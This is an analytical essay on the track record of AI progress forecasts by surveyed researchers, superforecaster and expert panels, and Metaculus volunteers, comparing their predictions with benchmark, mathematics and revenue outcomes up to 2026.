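In summer 2022 Grace's team put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones then came earlier than the group's median predictions and none came late. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

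Eight of the nine came so early that the experts had given each less than a 10% chance of happening by then, which is better evidence. Even if each of the 32 milestones had been given a 10% chance, we would expect only about three to have happened that early.

AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They gave 2025 for grouping objects and for writing simple Python programs, both of which AI had managed in 2021. Perhaps some respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something that already existed, and so read the question as harder than it was. Others may have had higher standards than the graders.

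Alexander tested the first of these excuses using ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones. No AI had met these when the experts answered, so they weren't trick questions. The experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

The surveyed researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2. They expected the Angry Birds milestone soonest.

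Alexander suggests that many respondents have no detailed model of progress and choose a wait that sounds reasonable. They give a task that seems moderately hard five to ten years, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept the same wait. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky. For history essays, a wait of about seven years was correct in 2016, but a wait of three years was too long in 2022.

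This seems plausible for most of the list, but not for mathematics, where researchers clearly did update on some evidence. Between the two surveys, the median for proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, and the median for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027.

### The thirteen-year shift and the wording of questions

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

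| Survey | Median for every task (HLMI) | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median HLMI date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. ChatGPT's release fell between the last two surveys. The larger list of venues probably doesn't explain the change, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The dates for specific milestones moved much less, by one year on average. This suggests that researchers aren't firmly committed to their dates for distant events.

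The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the 2023 median for occupations was 69 years later than the median for tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation also requires economic deployment. That would explain a gap if the survey had asked about deployment, but both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

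Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date.

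Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, those who had to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Using only one set would have given about 2040 or about 2057.

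Question wording can move the median by more than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because both surveys used the same wordings and the change was statistically significant among respondents asked to name years. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the 2022 answer of 37 years from both versions combined. Changes between rounds are therefore more trustworthy than the dates themselves, and anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' view should also mention 2116.

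As a third method, the team asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come towards human level since they started working in them, and extrapolated that rate of progress. The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This gives some reason to prefer the earlier date, though respondents had to guess how far their areas had come.

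The surveys also cover danger, but those forecasts cannot be scored yet. The median probability that HLMI leads to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts found that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of HLMI gave the same median on the survey's extinction questions as everyone else. This is a good answer to critics who suspected that worried researchers were more willing to take part, but it also means that much of the support for the figure comes from people who had hardly considered the subject.

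### Famous open problems in mathematics

The team ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. One of its milestones was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, the median forecast for this milestone was about 2054.

OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium problem the month the survey came out. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reported the result on 8 September, along with questions about how the company had obtained it. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 100 solutions to other problems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*,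 counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI assistance.

The researchers expected to wait about 30 years, but the wait was 21 months. There are now far too many results for the 2054 date to be right, however much credit Alpöge deserves for the Riemann hypothesis. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, so they misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with other work.

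Todd sees the mathematics forecast as one of many recent cases in which almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. The 2022 survey supports him, at least on language and programming. The 2016 survey doesn't contradict him, since most of its milestones that were overdue by 2023 had little to do with what language models are good at. But mathematics is an extreme case, and the 28-year error there isn't good evidence that researchers' dates for laundry or surgery are equally late.

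Other experts did somewhat better on an easier question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), where the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved such problems. He complains that people now say they always expected it, and name some later achievement that would change their minds.

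Few mathematicians seem to have expected it. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their responses in the days after OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and said he had thought one of them was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's AI had used it to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart.

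## Panels of superforecasters and experts

Most AI researchers who answer surveys have had little practice at forecasting, unlike superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. If their skill carries over to AI, they should do at least as well on AI questions as domain experts, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject.

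Three studies now have enough settled questions to test the panels' forecasts. So far superforecasters have mostly done worse than experts at predicting what AI would be able to do, though neither group has done well.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The two most important were MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong American high school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. MATH is hard for people too; the computer science students its creators tested scored between 40% and 90%.

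The contestants expected the best AI score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports smaller errors on the other two benchmarks. AI improved somewhat faster than the contestants expected at understanding video, and somewhat more slowly at recognising deliberately misleading images.

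The contestants' central guesses were poor, and they did not express enough uncertainty to excuse them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 30 points above that. The MMLU score was also far out in the tail of their forecast.

Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, commented under Steinhardt's post that without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have had perhaps a 40% chance of including the result. He didn't think his interval for MATH would have included the result even then. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, using software without the limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one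 in four chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it did in June 2022.

The MATH error was large only because the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the question settled. If its developers had waited one more day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The contestants would still have underestimated the pace of progress, because they didn't expect AI to pass 50% until 2025.

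Expertise in AI didn't help much with forecasting in 2021. Steinhardt had thought the contestants' forecasts for the MATH benchmark were surprisingly high, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The best scores that month were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Hypermind's contestants had an extra month and could have read his reasoning, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that someone could probably reach 74.2% by combining two existing models. The contestants did better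 on MATH, where the result was inside their fairly narrow range.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks himself and the volunteers on Metaculus about equal, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind's contestants. He scored himself on only two questions, so his own rank means little. The experts' and superforecasters' questions had not yet resolved, so he judged those two groups by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. The outcomes have since supported his judgment of both groups.

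He had expected the experts to do worse, because the researchers he talked to in 2021 were so far off. He thinks the later forecasts were better because they were formal and carried a small reward for accuracy, while the researchers in 2021 were making casual remarks in hallways.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the next century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy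 and for arguments that made other people more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled. Four were about AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

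| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, they are less damning than they look, because a well-calibrated forecaster will see a result in the top quarter of the forecast range one time in four. The experts' 25% for MMLU is therefore consistent with good calibration. The superforecasters' 7.2% means a result that high should occur about one time in fourteen, and the MATH result was nearly as surprising for them. All the errors were in the same direction, but scores on such tests tend to rise together, so the errors are not independent.

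On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, so by this measure both groups did very badly, with similar scores. Their log scores, −2.45 and −3.77, are much further apart because the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

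### How the groups tied

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

This is possible partly because four questions are a small share of 38. If the experts had scored 0.12 better on each of the four, as they did on the Olympiad question, the superforecasters could have made up the difference by scoring 0.014 better on each of the other 34. The institute used a different scoring method, but the arithmetic would be similar. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and almost any sensible person does well on those.

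The superforecasters also did better on some of the questions about green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. The superforecasters tended to expect less change than the experts, which helped them on carbon capture but hurt them on AI. A tie over the whole set of questions therefore doesn't mean that the two groups forecast AI equally well.

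Participants were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

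### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to send its members new questions about AI every month until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The same questions go to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. When a question asks for a quantity, each person gives three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The experts seem to take the surveys seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

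The four kinds of expert gave much the same answers, although one might expect company employees to predict faster progress than economists. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the people from industry work at one of five leading AI companies, so these results are weak evidence of what those companies' staff believe.

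The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

The table compares some of the panel's medians with outcomes to date.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
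| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% by the turn of 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2030 | Experts 33% | As above |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% for most of the panel | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

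**FrontierMath** is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to score 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If many of the errors were in the official answers, nobody could have scored 94% on the version the panel had in mind. But the panel clearly underestimated the pace of progress even on the old version. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%, more than half of what the experts expected five years later.

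**LiveCodeBench Pro** tests programming, and the panel predicted how AI would score on its hardest problems. The survey closed on 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

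A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had each solved one. The measure is noisy because one lucky solution would have moved the score by about half of the 14% that experts expected for 2026. Still, five problems is a lot more than the two implied by that forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the **80% time horizon**, as measured by METR, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel expected by December had therefore happened before some members answered.

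**AI-assisted work** also exceeded the panel's forecast, mainly because the forecast started from too low an estimate. The panel may have overestimated its growth. The survey showed panelists an estimate that AI had assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, so those who predicted 4% expected AI's share to double. The economists behind that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. If the newer figures are right, AI's share grew by only about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

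**Revenue** passed the superforecasters' median forecast about five months early, a modest error for a number growing so fast. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies and now thinks he may have been too optimistic. This is the only one of his formal forecasts he says that about.

These results make the panel's overall record look worse than it is, because a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. The questions about the end of 2025 don't have this problem, but there are few of them so far.

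The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as substantial help, the first quarter will have Brier scores below 0.04 and the second will have scores of at least 0.49. The institute estimates that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute plans to identify the most accurate individuals, whose forecasts may prove more useful than any group's median.

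### How the panel changed its mind

In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey, about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

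These revisions are small, given how quickly the benchmark forecasts had proved wrong. Perhaps the panel thought, reasonably, that a high score on mathematics problems is weak evidence of AI's effect on society. But the superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and ended up close to them.

On some other questions, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts did. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

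The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that beats 90% of professionals at almost all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The headline median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057. That is roughly when their forecasts with the assumption reach 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), since they gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The question also depended on whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it does.

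Questions about other people's opinions have already caused one misunderstanding. The institute asked its panel what share of them would, in 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the scenario most like reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The panel's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that 2030 would look most like the scenario. It corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers complained. The 23% doesn't measure how likely the panel thought rapid progress was, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario should answer 23%, even though she is also certain that most of them won't.

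### Why superforecasters expected less

The usual explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates. This works well in politics, where most governments survive the year and wars usually don't start, so a forecaster can assume that things will stay roughly as they are and adjust a little.

AI does have base rates, but they suggest rapid progress. A reader of Steinhardt's first results suggested looking at how fast scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who had started from cases like that would have thought a large jump on MATH much more likely. The forecasters probably chose the wrong comparison, and choosing the right one takes some knowledge of the field.

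The XPT provides some direct evidence that superforecasters lacked that knowledge. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict Minerva, whereas the experts may have heard about it in time. He allows that some superforecasters may have run out of time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the final forecasts were still too low.

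Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. In LEAP's first three surveys, 47% of the superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

People who know the field made similar mistakes, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation either. Both groups in the XPT predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, but a company has already spent more than $1 billion on one. The experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little, so the debate made the experts less accurate on that question. Another reader, commenting on Planned Obsolescence's post, suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much. That would help explain how a whole group could be so wrong, though the reader was relying only on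 personal impressions.

Todd follows AI closely but still underestimated how fast it would improve. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise over time. On many benchmarks, he says, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved for a year can rise sharply in the next.

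### Forecasting their own replacement

ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, compares AI systems' forecasting with that of superforecasters. In early 2026 the LEAP panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) and the public (2033).

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to using this evidence to call superforecasters "bullish". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it quotes the panel's own explanations. Many superforecasters expected AI to win early for reasons that had little to do with skill. They had made their forecasts for the benchmark once, in 2024, and the AI systems were answering different, later questions. Many of the questions were about weather, sport and share prices, where access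 to data matters more than judgement. New systems were also taking the test every two weeks, so one would eventually win by luck.

Those are good objections, but AI still arrived sooner than the panel expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters, though not beaten them. Good Judgment again complained about the old human scores, as *The copier line* recounts.

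A separate contest on Metaculus avoids that problem because people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the spring and summer of 2025. People still took the top four individual places, though. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that AI is now close.

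### Where caution was right

Forecasts of little change have been much more accurate for the economy than for benchmarks. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who is otherwise critical of them, agrees that it hasn't. Companies take time to reorganise their work around a new tool, and software is only part of GDP.

Caution also helped in the XPT, on the many unlikely events that didn't happen, and on Steinhardt's benchmark of misleading images, the only one of his four on which AI improved more slowly than the contestants expected. These successes don't make up for the errors on mathematics and programming, but they suggest that superforecasters' instincts are more reliable for quantities that change slowly than for test scores.

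Self-driving cars will be a good test, because success depends on permits, factories and public trust as well as software. At the end of 2024 they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects 20% by the end of 2030, the public expects 12% and the superforecasters expect 8%. A second test comes from the XPT, where experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI for decades, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave it a 1% chance.

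## Open platforms and volunteer forecasters

Anyone can forecast on an open platform and skip any question they like, whereas organisers choose the members of an expert panel. Open platforms can collect thousands of forecasts cheaply, but people who volunteer to forecast AI probably follow it more closely than most and may already have strong views about where it is going.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

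Metaculus is the largest source of volunteer forecasts about AI. Its users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a date or quantity. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that users stake no money. They compete for medals, leaderboard places and some cash prizes, and many just like being right.

The main figure for each question is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. One extreme forecast usually has little effect on a median. If five people say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 95%, their unweighted median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the last person said 50%. The extra weight on recent forecasts helps the figure keep up with the news, but it also gives more influence to people who update often. Metaculus excludes bots by default and hides the figure when a question opens so that the earliest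 forecasts don't sway later ones.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme. This made little difference across the site as a whole. For questions that settled in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

### The record on AI questions

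In Metaculus's early years, volunteers seem to have slightly overestimated AI progress. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 settled questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. Under those forecasts, a result that low would have about a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent, but Dillon points out that they probably weren't. Most of the questions covered very short periods, with a median of 77 days.

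The forecasts of quantities had a clearer fault, which was overconfidence. Only 2 of 16 results fell inside the crowd's middle 50% range, when about 8 should have. Well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly about one time in 480, again assuming independence. The misses were evenly split between faster and slower progress than predicted, so the volunteers weren't biased in one direction. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI. For example, Bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips, and sometimes a benchmark score didn't improve because nobody had tried to improve it.

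Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023, after a critic had described its AI forecasts as near chance. The critic had used a subset of questions with a Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better). On all 64 settled yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, Metaculus reports a continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is also better, of 0.096 for the Community Prediction and 0.172 for a flat forecast, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. Metaculus was defending its own product, but these scores are better than uninformed guessing would produce. Still, 0.207 is almost twice the score of 0.108 for the site's 2021 questions, perhaps because AI questions are harder or the volunteers are worse at them.

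The crowd's score in this analysis comes from a changing group of people who each picked the questions that interested them. The 2,052 people who forecast on the yes-or-no questions made about five forecasts each, including updates, so most of them can't have answered more than a small share of the 64 questions.

The most detailed study, Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), covers a prize tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had settled clearly. The crowd's average log score on those was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions about dates and quantities. On this version of the log score, a flat forecast gets 0 and higher is better. If the scores use natural logarithms, as Metaculus' current ones do, the crowd typically gave the true value about twice as much weight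 as a flat forecast would, compared with almost nine times as much on the site as a whole. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than a flat one.

That comparison is a little unfair to the tournament, because the score depends on the range the question writer chose. A flat forecast over a very wide range is easy to beat. Making the range four times as wide would raise the score of an unchanged crowd forecast by about 1.4, nearly the whole gap between 0.70 and 2.17. The tournament may therefore have scored lower because its questions had narrower ranges. Prieto suggests they may also have been harder or attracted less careful forecasts.

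The direction of the errors is more informative. Over all the questions, the results were spread about as evenly through the forecast distributions as they should have been. But this was because opposite errors cancelled out:

| Type of question | How the crowd did |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Expected too much |
| Number of research papers | Expected too much |
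| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices | Expected slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

Prieto has doubts about concluding from these results that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world come more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also settled before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon after.

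When the crowd was too optimistic, its forecasts tended to be far off. If forecasts are well calibrated, results fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as they fall below the 10th, but here more results fell below the 10th than between the two. Accuracy didn't depend on the number of forecasters, at least between about 25 and 100, so attracting more volunteers probably wouldn't have helped.

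Choosing the forecasters might have made a difference. A mix of Metaculus' best users and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of questions from 2019 and 2020, and they averaged 1.77 on questions about quantities. However, only 11 such questions had settled, and they were different from the ones in the later set.

### Waiting for general AI

News reports about Metaculus usually quote its forecasts for general AI, which nobody can score yet. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. In July 2025 the median answer was May 2027. By June 2026 it was June 2028, and in October 2026 it was September 2027.

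AI is solving famous problems in mathematics, but this question is still open because of its resolution criteria. A single system has to explore every room of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It has to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and AI companies rarely reveal exactly what that data contains. It also has to pass the kind of Turing test that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

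The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone bothers to run an odd set of tests on one system, and whether Metaculus' staff accept the evidence. Forecasters seem to disagree about this. In October 2026, they still put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September of that year. Some may have believed that an existing system qualified, and others may not have updated their answers.

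A second question sets a higher standard. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question made for a prediction market, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also have general skill with robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers this requirement too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI.

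According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was about 50 years away in 2020 but had fallen to 2031 by December 2024. It has moved back and forth since then. The median was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by October 2025, November 2030 in October 2026, and April 2030 again in December 2026.

The crowd's forecast date for general AI has moved so much earlier since 2020 that either the early forecasts or the recent ones are wrong by decades. AI's progress since then makes the early ones look worse, but no one can confirm the recent ones until general AI arrives. The crowd also shifted its forecast by three years in eight months and later reversed most of that change, which is a reason not to take any single month's figure too seriously.

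### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, invited people to forecast how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom heard about it through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Almost three-quarters of participants said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

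The table shows their main forecasts. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
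| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

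A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert's solution. The starting values are from after December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it, so the last column may not show the final figure.

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores, especially since several scores were changing very quickly. The forecasters' intervals were also about right, since an average of 81% of intervals contained the result across the five benchmarks. But only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and those respondents may have been more careful than the rest.

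The near-perfect median for FrontierMath involved some luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best score was 2%, and their median was about 30% below the final result. People who answered later had seen the score jump to 24%, and their median was about 10% too high.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts for Cybench were the furthest off. Many respondents thought companies wouldn't report high scores on this hacking test because such scores might worry regulators and the public. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because companies work hard to do well on it.

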